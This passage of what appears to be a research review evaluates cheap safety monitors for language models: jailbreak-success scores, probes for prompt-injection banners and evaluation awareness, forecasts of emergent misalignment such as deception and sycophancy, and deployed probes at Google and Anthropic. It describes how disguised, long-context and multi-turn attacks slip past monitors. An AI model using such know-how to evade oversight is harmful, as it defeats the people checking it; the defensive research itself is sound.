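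A simple explanation is that models refuse the requests they recognise as harmful. If the score picks up the same recognition, the highest-scoring requests will be the ones the model refuses. The results for four other scores based on the model's internals fit this explanation, with outcome AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248. So does the result for Llama Guard, which judges the prompt text separately from the model and had an AUROC of 0.507, about chance. Luo and colleagues treat their own similar explanation as a hypothesis, because the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

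### What the filter blocked

To see how this would affect a service, Luo and colleagues set a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe prompts, and it flagged 5.7% of a new batch. They then applied it to the 100 disguised harmful requests.

| | Would have succeeded | Would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 4 | 31 |
| Passed | 23 | 42 |

The filter's sensitivity is 35% if every harmful prompt counts as unsafe, but 15% (4 out of 27) if only the successful ones count. The model would have handled most of the blocked requests safely anyway.

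The filter reduced the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 27% before filtering to 35% of those that passed, but only because most of the requests the filter removed would have failed anyway.

The filter also did better than random blocking. Blocking 5.7% of all prompts at random would stop 1.5 of the 27 successful requests on average, while the filter stopped four. With so few cases this advantage is uncertain, since by our calculation random blocking would stop four or more about 7% of the time. A fairer criticism is that the filter stopped few successful requests for the number of harmful requests it blocked. It blocked 35 harmful requests, and a score unrelated to success would have stopped nine or ten of the successful ones by blocking the same number.

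A looser threshold, which flagged 11.1% of safe prompts, blocked 59 of the 73 failures and 8 of the 27 successes. Luo and colleagues estimate that the reversed ranking explains only 24% of the successful requests that got past the stricter threshold. The filter would have missed 53% of them even if they had been undisguised, so its main weakness at that threshold was low sensitivity, which a test of intent alone might also have revealed.

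### How general the reversal is

Some templates succeeded more often than others and also lowered scores more, which could produce a reversal across templates even if there were none within each template. This explains part of the reversal. When Luo and colleagues adjusted for the template, the outcome AUROC rose from 0.220 to 0.333 (interval 0.236 to 0.444), still below the chance level of 0.5.

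The labels are a weaker part of the evidence, since the judges disagreed and nobody checked the answers by hand. A second judge, Qwen3 14B, counted only 14 successes, all among Llama Guard's 27, although the outcome AUROC was again 0.220. A third judge marked about 30% of plain refusals as successful attacks, so Luo and colleagues left it out of their conclusions.

The reversal is common in these tests but not universal. Qwen 2.5 7B, scored from its own activations, had an outcome AUROC of 0.078, but only 10 requests succeeded against it. Mistral 7B had an outcome AUROC of 0.470, close to chance, but it had already complied with 68 of the 100 plain requests, so the disguises had little left to change. On 350 disguised requests from another collection, WildJailbreak, Llama's score had an outcome AUROC of 0.359. A filter would need the score to rank successful requests reliably above failed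 ones, and it did so in none of the conditions that Luo and colleagues counted.

The information to predict success was nevertheless present before the model answered. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same internal measurements, this time labelling each request by whether it succeeded. Its AUROC was 0.930 on disguised requests left out of its training and 0.875 on a template it had never seen. With 35 blocks, it would have let through about 4 successful requests instead of 23. This comparison includes only harmful requests, so the service can't use it to estimate how many harmless ones the new classifier would block.

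The advantage was much smaller on WildJailbreak, where the same training procedure reached 0.725 and a classifier using only word frequencies reached 0.651. A service could train its own score this way, but it would have to collect new outcomes whenever it changed models.

### Similarity to a safe average

A score can also fail to measure the property in its name. Kadadekar audited one example, a rule that scores similarity to the average of known-safe responses. A published detector of models with hidden triggers uses this rule. The rule is attractive because it needs no unsafe examples, but the direction from safe to unsafe cannot be determined without them.

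Let μₛ and μᵤ be the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses, and let z be the embedding of a new response, scaled to length 1. The score is z·μₛ/|μₛ|. On average, safe responses score higher than unsafe ones by:

(|μₛ|² − μₛ·μᵤ)/|μₛ|

Scoring a response's vector z by its similarity to the mean safe vector, z·μₛ, can give unsafe responses a higher average score than safe ones. In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose μₛ is (0.6, 0.2) and the mean unsafe vector μᵤ is (0.7, 0.1). Safe responses then score |μₛ|² = 0.40 on average, and unsafe responses score μₛ·μᵤ = 0.44. Scoring with z·(μₛ − μᵤ) avoids this problem because the average safe score minus the average unsafe score becomes |μₛ − μᵤ|², which is never negative. This version needs unsafe examples to estimate μᵤ.

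Kadadekar compared the two versions using four embedding models and three datasets. People labelled the responses in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and Kadadekar kept only prompts with both a safe and an unsafe response. In Aegis, a panel of language models supplied the labels, and the prompts were not matched. The ranges in the table span the results from the four embedding models.

| AUROC of each score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
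|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe average | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the response | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve style features | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |

Similarity to the safe average was close to useless on the first two datasets, and on the third it tended to be higher for unsafe examples than for safe ones. Flipping its sign would help on Aegis but not on BeaverTails, and choosing the right sign requires unsafe examples. A classifier trained on style features such as length, punctuation and the share of capital letters did better than similarity to the safe average on every dataset.

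The corrected score contains information about safety, but it would still make a poor screen because a service using it would withhold most of its safe responses. At a threshold meant to let 5% of unsafe responses through, only 15% to 26% of the safe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF and 7% to 10% of those in BeaverTails passed.

Kadadekar also tried replacing the labelled unsafe examples with a mixture of unlabelled responses. If a share π of the mixture is unsafe, subtracting its average from the safe average gives π(μₛ − μᵤ), where μₛ and μᵤ are the safe and unsafe averages. This difference points in the right direction but shrinks as unsafe responses become rarer, and small differences between the samples can obscure it. With 5% unsafe responses in the mixture, the AUROC was 0.460 to 0.563. With 80 to 634 labelled unsafe responses instead, it was 0.571 to 0.791. A chat service, where unsafe responses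 are rare, would therefore need to label some unsafe responses.

These results apply to similarity to a single average, not to every method that learns only from safe examples. The hidden-trigger detector has an easier task than the one in the audit, because the responses it is meant to flag are about different subjects from the safe ones.

### Matching the prompts and trying simple features

On the full PKU-SafeRLHF collection, a score based only on the prompt predicted the safety of the response with an AUROC between 0.741 and 0.831, because some prompts attract more unsafe responses than others. A response score tested on that collection could therefore do well by recognising dangerous subjects. Matching prompts, so that each had one safe and one unsafe response, reduced the prompt-only AUROC to exactly 0.500. On Aegis it was still 0.621 to 0.649, which may explain part of the corrected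 score's good result there.

The length and style rows in the table are *nuisance baselines*, scores built from features that should not determine safety. If a more complex score can't beat them, it may be measuring the same features. The right comparison depends on the task. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compares probes for false statements with the model's own confidence in the words it produces. Confidence did better than the probes in six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters.

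A weak baseline can make a score look better than it is. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tests a probe that uses a model's activations to predict when the model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a word-frequency classifier, but only 0.033 higher (interval −0.074 to 0.141) than that of a baseline using entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its output. Comparing the probe only with word frequencies would have overstated how much the activations added.

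Probes can clearly beat simple features, though. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for unsafe requests scored between 0.878 and 0.931 on XSTest, a set that contrasts unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The best text-only classifier scored 0.728. The probes also scored higher on OR-Bench, but for one model the difference was only 0.03.

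### Removing or replacing the suspected cue

A more specific check is to remove the feature that a score may depend on. One audit, published as a forum post, tested a probe that was supposed to detect whether a model believed someone was monitoring it. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the author removed a single tag from the prompt, but barely changed when the author removed a random passage of the same length. The author concluded that the probe had been detecting the tag, not a belief.

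The result is less conclusive than it looks, because the tag was how the model could infer that it was being monitored. If it was the only clue, removing it would also have removed the belief, and even a perfect probe for that belief would have dropped to chance. Giving the model the same information in different words would be a better test. There was some further evidence, since removing the probe's direction from the model's activations left its behaviour unchanged. In a comparison case, removing a direction associated with refusal cut the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed it by only 2 percentage points.

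*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, recommends this kind of causal test, along with control tasks and repetition on different splits of the data. For a screen, the causal test seems less important than the other two, because a score can detect a problem without measuring its cause.

Replacing a cue can be more informative than removing it. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied a model that operates websites from screenshots. They added banners containing malicious instructions to some screenshots and trained a probe to detect them. They then changed the banners' content but kept their position, colour and, where there was text, font.

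| Banner content | AUROC against pages without a banner | AUROC of malicious banners against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separated gibberish banners from clean pages as well as it separated attacks from clean pages, and it could not distinguish gibberish from attacks. It seems to detect mainly whether a banner with text is present, so a screen built on it would probably flag many ordinary pop-ups. But the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, so the probe may also respond to some of the text's meaning. The test used one model, 20 recorded tasks and only five harmless instructions, and the interval around 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647.

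When Li and colleagues hid the instructions in a page's text instead, the probe's AUROC was only 0.705 or 0.771, depending on where they put the text. A classifier using four simple numbers scored 1.000. One of those numbers was how much longer the prompt was than the same prompt without the attack. No real system would have that number, so the perfect score shows a flaw in the test and is not evidence that the classifier would be useful.

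Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a similar design to correct a score. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from a real user, but test questions often have a recognisable format, such as multiple choice. Devbunova used test prompts and user prompts in both test and conversational formats. A probe trained in the usual way labelled 94.5% of the user prompts in test format as tests, but none of the test prompts in conversational format. After training on all four combinations, it labelled 7.2% of those user prompts and 100% of those test prompts as tests.

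The repaired probe may have learned another shortcut, which is to detect the collection a prompt came from. All the user prompts came from ShareGPT, and the test prompts came from other collections. The probe also labelled none of the 920 prompts from two safety test sets as tests, which is hard to explain if it had learned the general difference between test prompts and user prompts. Devbunova takes this as a reason not to use such probes as general safety monitors. Developers can control only for the features they think of, so other features may still differ between the two sets of prompts.

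### One AUROC for twelve conditions

Even a well-controlled score can work in one setting and fail in another. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* presents a score based on a model's logits, the raw numbers used to compute its token probabilities. At each token, the score compares the logits of words typical of compliance, such as "sure", with those of words typical of refusal, such as "sorry". The main measure is how soon the refusal logits exceed the compliance logits. If this happens early, the attack has probably failed.

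The experiment covered four models and three kinds of attack, with 60 harmful requests in each of the 12 combinations. Over all 720 cases, the AUROC for predicting whether an attack succeeded was 0.784. Within individual combinations, it ranged from 0.519, for one attack on Qwen, to 0.987, for the same attack on Llama. The 0.987 figure is based on only five successful attacks.

As with pooled correlations, differences between the groups can produce much of this figure. Success rates ranged from 5% to 80% across combinations of model and kind of attack. By our calculation, a score that ignored the individual request and gave each case the overall success rate of its combination would have a pooled AUROC of 0.80, although it would be no better than chance within any combination. Only 6% of the pairs of successful and failed attacks used to compute the pooled AUROC involve the same model and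 the same kind of attack. A service that runs one model therefore needs the results for that model.

Pooling also changes which score looks best. The logit score had a pooled AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.748 for a search for refusal keywords. But averaged over the 12 combinations, the keyword search scored higher, at 0.702 compared with 0.679. The logit score can still be useful because it is available after a few tokens, while the service can still stop the answer.

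A stopping rule based on this score cut the overall success rate of attacks from 39.6% to 13.1% and never interrupted plain harmless questions. It did interrupt 46% of harmless requests written in the same formats as the attacks, which a modified rule reduced to 12.6%. The original rule would have prevented none of the 41 successful attacks that were spread over several turns across the four models.

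## Forecasting misbehaviour before and during fine-tuning

A team that fine-tunes models can compute a score before training starts, then train the model whatever the score is and check whether it misbehaves. The outcome can't influence the score because it doesn't exist yet, whereas Messenger's thresholds were set using the same models they sorted. But the researchers in this section tested their forecasts on training runs they had already finished, so the protection depends on how well they kept the outcomes out of the forecaster.

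Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave broadly. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations.

### Reading the data before training

Chen and colleagues forecast whether training a model on a particular dataset will make a particular failure more common. Their benchmark has over 5,000 of these forecasting questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They found the answers by giving each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, before and after training. Each multiple-choice question has one misaligned option. They say a failure has "emerged" if the model picks that option significantly more often after training and the increase is larger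 than the same model usually shows after training on harmless factual questions and answers.

The forecast uses four signals, all available before training:

- α is how often this failure emerged in earlier training runs.
- γ is how coherently the dataset pushes towards this failure. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 training examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns, and then Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and gives a score from 0 to 100.
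- B is the dataset's highest γ for any of the failures, a sign of how broadly it might corrupt a model.
- b is how often the model picked the misaligned option before training.

Chen and colleagues rescale each signal to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of the four into a probability:

z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

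The forecast is 12% if all four signals are average and 48% if γ and B are both one standard deviation above average. B is the largest of the γ scores, so the two signals nearly duplicate each other (correlation 0.97), and the forecasts are just as good without γ. The negative weight on γ therefore doesn't mean that targeted data are safer.

Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets. Each of the 426 test questions pairs a held-out model with a held-out dataset. The researchers did not hold out failures, because calculating α requires a record of how often each one has emerged before. The test therefore doesn't cover kinds of failure that nobody has measured yet, which the paper leaves to future work.

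| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecasting the overall rate, 22% (calculated) | 0.50 | 0.173 |
| Open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| α alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Leading language models given 100 training examples but no signals had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Their AUROCs rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when Chen and colleagues also showed them how the same dataset had affected weaker models. The logistic regression was also well calibrated. Its forecasts differed from observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the prompted models. Once GPT-5.6 Sol had the signals, it ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, but its probabilities were so inaccurate that forecasting 22% for every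 case would have given a better Brier score.

α alone beats every prompted model without using the data, because some failures emerge more often than others. But α doesn't help a team choose between datasets, because it is the same for all of them, and among questions about a single failure its AUROC is exactly 0.5. On that comparison, the full forecaster reaches 0.792 and a version that never reads the data reaches 0.700. Among questions about a single dataset, reading the data adds nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that their forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with only a weak correction for the model that will learn from it.

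Used as a screen with a 5% false positive rate, the forecaster would probably miss about two-thirds of bad outcomes, as other scores with an AUROC near 0.80 do. The AUROC is also less certain than it would be if the 426 questions came from separate training runs, because they come from only 27. When Chen and colleagues split the models and datasets at random 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

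The evidence is also partly circular, because GPT-5 reads the datasets for the forecast and also helped filter the deliberately flawed ones. The researchers kept an example in those datasets only if GPT-5 could identify its flaw, so the forecaster may do worse on data whose harm is harder to see.

### Watching checkpoints during training

A team can also check the model during fine-tuning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* does this using activations in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before training, the researchers find a direction in the activations for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction runs from the average activation when the model is told to lack the trait to the average when it is told to show it.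 Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and measure how far its average activation has moved along each direction. A regression fitted separately for each model then predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven movements.

For the reference standard, each checkpoint answers 72 open-ended questions once, and GPT-4o grades the answers. The researchers drop refusals, unrelated code and incoherent text, and count a remaining answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 out of 100. They call a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the gradable answers are misaligned. When all 72 are gradable, that means at least five, so one answer can change the label. We calculate that a checkpoint with a true misalignment rate of 4% would count as dangerous about 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% would count as safe about 14% of the time.

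The researchers chose the 6% threshold using only the calibration runs. They had trained each combination of model and dataset three times, so they fitted the monitor on two of the repeats and predicted the third. They scored thresholds from 1% to 20% on a measure that gives extra weight to positive predictive value. The 5% threshold scored slightly higher than 6% (93.6 against 93.4), but they preferred 6% because the monitor missed only 8.4% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 16.0% at 5%.

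The researchers used the same number to define which checkpoints are dangerous and to set when the alarm goes off, so they were partly choosing the definition that their monitor could predict best. A company should first decide what rate of misaligned answers it can accept, and then test how well the monitor detects checkpoints that exceed it.

They then tested the monitor on 36 new runs with three new datasets, and under several harder conditions. The table gives the results for one type of regression, a random forest.

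| Test | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three new datasets | 4 of 217 | 5 of 251 | 0.989 |
| Reckless and careful answers to the same sports prompts | 6 of 96 | 2 of 216 | 0.992 |
| New datasets, with the trait instructions reworded | 19 of 217 | 5 of 251 | 0.984 |
| New datasets, training all of the model's weights | 83 of 382 | 0 of 86 | 0.931 |
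| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), without its own calibration | 0 of 49 | 5 of 68 | 0.992 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, without its own calibration | 55 of 55 | 0 of 62 | 0.832 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, after its own calibration | 9 of 55 | 0 of 62 | 0.930 |

The first row shows the best result for any score in this report so far, and simpler measures don't explain it. On the same checkpoints, a monitor based on training loss missed 47% of the dangerous ones, and monitors using seven random directions missed 44% on average. The sports test is also good evidence, because the two groups of runs used the same prompts and differed only in the answers. Training on the careful answers moved Llama's activations 72% as far as training on the reckless ones, but never set off the alarm at the end of a run.

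In the lower rows, as in Gao's results on monitors for agents, the ranking holds up fairly well but the threshold fails. The worst case is Qwen 2.5 14B, with an AUROC of 0.83 but a sensitivity of zero. In another test, the researchers continued training models that were already misaligned, and a monitor calibrated on a clean starting model never went off.

Even the first row depends on having the right calibration data. All 217 dangerous checkpoints came from two datasets of bad advice, and the calibration runs included bad medical advice. When the researchers left the medical runs out of the calibration data and tried to predict them, the monitors for Qwen and Gemma missed every dangerous checkpoint. In a later test that used no bad professional advice for calibration, the monitors missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints if the calibration data included the reckless sports answers, and 68%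 if it didn't. A team therefore needs some runs that have already gone wrong, preferably with the same model, and has to evaluate those runs in full before the monitor saves it any work.

The monitor also gives little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, four triggered the alarm before the behaviour crossed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint and four later. The monitor is better treated as a quick way to decide when to run the behavioural test. All five false alarms in the first row came from runs that later became dangerous, and none came from the 12 runs that stayed safe. But those 12 all used the same dataset, and even if we treat them as independent, a monitor that wrongly stops a quarter of safe runs could have stopped none of them by chance.

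### Borrowing a direction from another model family

Calibration would take much less work if a team could apply what it learned from one company's models to another's. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, concludes that screening across model families is feasible but correction isn't. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code. For each model, Syed subtracted the original's average activation on 115 prompts from the fine-tuned version's. The resulting direction separated the two versions' activations with 99.6% accuracy in all four families.

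Syed computed the direction from the same 115 prompts used to test it, so that number can't be read as a detection rate. The test also compares a model with its own fine-tuned copy, so any training that shifted the activations consistently might score as well. To address this, Syed ran a control in which a Qwen model trained on secure code gave an accuracy of 50.0% and an effect size of 0.0. I find this result hard to interpret, because projecting two groups with different averages onto the line between those averages always produces a gap. An effect of zero therefore means that training on secure code hardly changed the activations, which is odd given how much the careful sports answers changed them. Somebody should check that the secure-code training took effect.

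To move a direction between families, Syed used linear regression to translate one model's activations into another's. The claim about screening cites accuracies of 77% to 90% for five pairs of models. Across all twelve pairs the range is 23% to 93%, and 50% would be chance. The three pairs that end in Gemma are especially uncertain:

| From | To | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Gemma | 23% | 4% to 97% |
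| Ministral | Gemma | 90% | 20% to 97% |
| Llama | Gemma | 93% | 8% to 97% |

These accuracies are for single prompts, and a screen that averaged over many prompts could do better. A more basic problem is that the cross-family test includes no harmlessly fine-tuned models. Its four models were all trained on the same insecure code, so the test can't measure how often the method flags harmless fine-tunes, which a company screening other people's models needs to know.

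The evidence on correction is better. Syed subtracted the direction from the activations as the model answered and counted the answers containing code. When the direction came from the same model, the count fell by between 21 and 51 out of 115, and in three of the four families random directions of the same size reduced it much less. When the direction came from another family, the count fell by between 13 and 46 in six of the twelve pairs, but random or unrelated directions often reduced it about as much, so Syed reasonably concludes that the borrowed directions were disrupting the model in general.

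### What "I" and "Sure" stand for

A forecast can also apply to a single training example. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, designed one for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data. They wanted to know whether learning from an example would make the model less safe. Grades for finished answers don't allow this calculation, because there is no direct way to compute how a small change in each weight affects a grade. They used a substitute based on the first word of the model's answer to a harmful request:

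S = logit("I") − logit("Sure")

"I" stands for refusals such as "I can't help with that", and "Sure" stands for compliance. The method calculates how each training example would change the model's weights and treats the example as harmful if that change would lower S.

However, "I" also begins compliant answers such as "I can help with that". When Hu and colleagues trained on harmful answers that began with "I can help" instead of "Sure", the logit for "Sure" still rose significantly. This supports "Sure" as a sign of compliance, but it doesn't establish that "I" is a sign of refusal. Training on answers that begin with "I" should also make "I" more likely, so S could stay the same or rise while the model becomes less safe.

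The ambiguity matters less in GradShield because the method calculates S on the original model, before any fine-tuning, and a well-trained model that starts its answer to a harmful request with "I" is usually about to refuse. S would be much harder to trust as a score for finished models. The logit score in the previous section used words like "sorry", which seem less likely to open a helpful answer. Refusal also has limits as a predictor. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that how often a model refused its training prompts beforehand barely predicted its later compliance with harmful requests (a rank correlation of 0.10 across nine conditions).

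GradShield worked as a filter in most of its tests. After Llama 3.1 8B trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones, attacks succeeded 98% of the time. Filtering the data first with GradShield reduced this to 1%, and filtering with Llama Guard reduced it to 7%. On subtler examples that don't look harmful, GradShield reduced the rate from 75% to 1%, while Llama Guard reduced it only to 53%. When 90% of the data were harmful, though, one round of filtering left the rate at 95% and a second left it at 25%. GradShield's design handles this by having the company run a full safety evaluation after each round and reject the job if the model keeps failing, so a bad S wastes computing time but doesn't by itself let an unsafe model through.

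### Broken models can look unsafe

All of these tests depend on measuring a model's behaviour after training, but fine-tuning sometimes damages the model so badly that its answers stop making sense. This happened when the trait-space researchers trained all of Mistral's weights on a dataset of number sequences. The average misalignment rate on the 72 questions was 29.7%, about as high as for models trained on bad advice, but the number of gradable answers ranged from 17 to 68 across the three repeats. The researchers attributed the result to the model breaking rather than to misalignment.

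Dropping incoherent answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because it leaves fewer answers to count. With 17 gradable answers, two bad ones are enough for a checkpoint to be labelled dangerous, compared with five out of 72. Answers that barely pass the coherence check may also be strange enough to get a low alignment score.

This can also make a monitor look better than it is. The researchers say they exclude the broken model from their claims about detection, but the 382 dangerous checkpoints in their test of full training come from all 36 runs. The monitor made no errors on the broken model's checkpoints, so any labelled dangerous count as successes. Without them, the miss rate would rise from 22% to at most 24%. The effect is small here because only three of the 36 runs broke.

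Cruder measures are more likely to misclassify answers. Messenger's search for refusal phrases, for example, would count gibberish as compliance. Syed counts any answer containing code as misaligned, even if the code is harmless, whereas the trait-space grading excludes unrelated code, so the same answer could count as a failure in one study and be left out of the other.

### From corrupted datasets to ordinary ones

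Researchers corrupt datasets on purpose because they need enough bad outcomes to study. Chen and colleagues had 95 bad outcomes among their 426 test questions. If the rate had been only 1%, they would have needed about 9,500 questions to get as many.

The same forecast or alarm indicates a lower chance of failure on ordinary data, where failures are rarer. If failures emerged in 2% of a company's cases instead of 22%, a forecast of 50% would correspond to an actual chance of about 7%. If 1% of checkpoints were dangerous, about two in three of the trait-space monitor's alarms would be false.

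We can't assume that ordinary data are harmless. Four of the nine test datasets in Chen and colleagues' study had no deliberate flaws, including three samples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. Mixing sycophantic examples into UltraChat, up to half of the data, only slightly raised the share of failures that emerged, so some failures must have emerged from clean UltraChat too. Ordinary chat data may be less benign than they look, as the paper suggests, or the allowance for normal drift, which came from factual questions and answers, may be too small for conversations.

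Chen and colleagues also used their signals to remove 244 of 1,000 clean UltraChat examples before training. The table gives the average increase in misaligned choices after training, in percentage points.

| Model | No filtering | Filtering with the forecast | Removing 244 examples at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

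Filtering the data by the forecast clearly helped Qwen and helped Nemotron a little, but for GPT-4.1 it worked less well than deleting examples at random. In 1,500 Petri audit conversations with the GPT-4.1 versions, filtering made no detectable difference to how concerning their behaviour was, possibly because there was too little misbehaviour to remove. When 10% of the examples were sycophantic, filtering cut the increase in sycophancy by 26% for Qwen and 59% for Nemotron.

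False alarms on ordinary data can also be much more common than the short test runs suggest. The trait-space researchers trained their four models on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions, for about five times as long as usual. None became dangerous, but an alarm based only on how far the activations had moved along their main direction flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. The researchers fixed this by adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and making the alarm account for the number of training steps. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice, and flagged no Alpaca checkpoints for three of the models and 2.8% for Gemma. It goes off when the estimated probability of danger passes 50%, and moving that threshold slightly in either direction causes many more errors. At 40% it would have flagged a quarter of Qwen's harmless checkpoints,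 and at 60% it would have missed a quarter of Llama's dangerous ones.

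## Cheap monitors in deployed systems

Google and Anthropic already run low-compute safety scores on live traffic. Google uses probes to look for cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini, and Anthropic screens conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both companies could measure how well their screens work on real users, which outside researchers can't do. They publish little evidence of this kind, and most of the error rates they give come from test sets.

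### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Detecting attacks is hard because network defenders ask much the same questions as attackers. The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all short: 1,928 attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Real prompts can be far longer, since Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so the researchers also tested the probes on requests buried in large amounts of code.

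A probe scores every token and then combines the scores into one number, most simply by averaging them. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 200 tokens makes up 0.02% of the tokens being averaged, and a probe that averages missed 99% of the long attacks. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still drown out the harmful ones, and it missed 88% of them.

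Taking the highest score avoids the dilution but causes false alarms, because a long prompt has more chances to produce one high score by chance. A probe that used the peak of a running average caught 98% of long attacks but also flagged 14% of long harmless prompts. The researchers' preferred design is a compromise that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages.

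| Classifier | Flagged, short ordinary prompts | Flagged, long ordinary prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Probe, peak of running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
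| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The preferred probe does about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on short attacks but misses twice as many multi-turn attacks. By our calculation, the percentages fit a test of 231 long attacks, so the probe's apparent lead on those amounts to seven prompts and could easily be chance.

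The paper's text says that one variant of this probe beats all the language models. But in the results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro do better than every probe on the overall measure, a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probes' low cost is a better reason to use them than their accuracy.

Even a false positive rate of 0.7% is too high for a probe that blocks prompts by itself. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, we calculate that about one flag in 78 would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore pair the probe with Gemini, which checks the uncertain cases. One combination had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars for most settings overlap, and the researchers compared settings on the test data, so the cost saving is much better established than the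 reduction in error.

They say this work informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini, but they don't say which design Google chose, where it set the threshold, what happens to a flagged prompt or how often the live probes are wrong. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, a model it released in October 2026, lists probes among the live safeguards, but the details are vague, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

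### Accuracy at low false positive rates

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of reusing the computation a model already does. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful part of their test set included about 2,500 prompts that red-teamers had used to get harmful answers.

One method is to retrain a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, leaving the other layers shared. Another is a suffix probe, which adds a question about harm to the end of the prompt and reads the activations there. The table compares these with separate classifiers of different sizes, giving the compute each uses as a percentage of the main model's. The figures for the retrained layer and for the two probes that use the least compute are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design secret.

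| Method | Cost | Accuracy compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 0.1% | Worse than one costing 0.6% |
| Probe, peak of running average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to one costing 25% |

Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement.

These comparisons use the log-space AUROC, the variant mentioned earlier that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. It puts those rates on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. In the ordinary AUROC, the range from 0.1% to 1% makes up less than 1% of the scale. If we scale the log-space measure so that a perfect score gets 1, a useless score gets about 0.02. The score with r = 0.5 used earlier has an ordinary AUROC of 0.79, but its log-space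 AUROC would be only about 0.16. The score catches 45% of unsafe cases at a false positive rate of 10%, 12% at 1% and under 3% at 0.1%.

### The cost and sensitivity of two stages

Cunningham and colleagues also put each cheap method in front of their strongest classifier. If f is the share of harmless items that the cheap check passes on, the average cost is:

total cost = cost of cheap check + f × cost of expensive check

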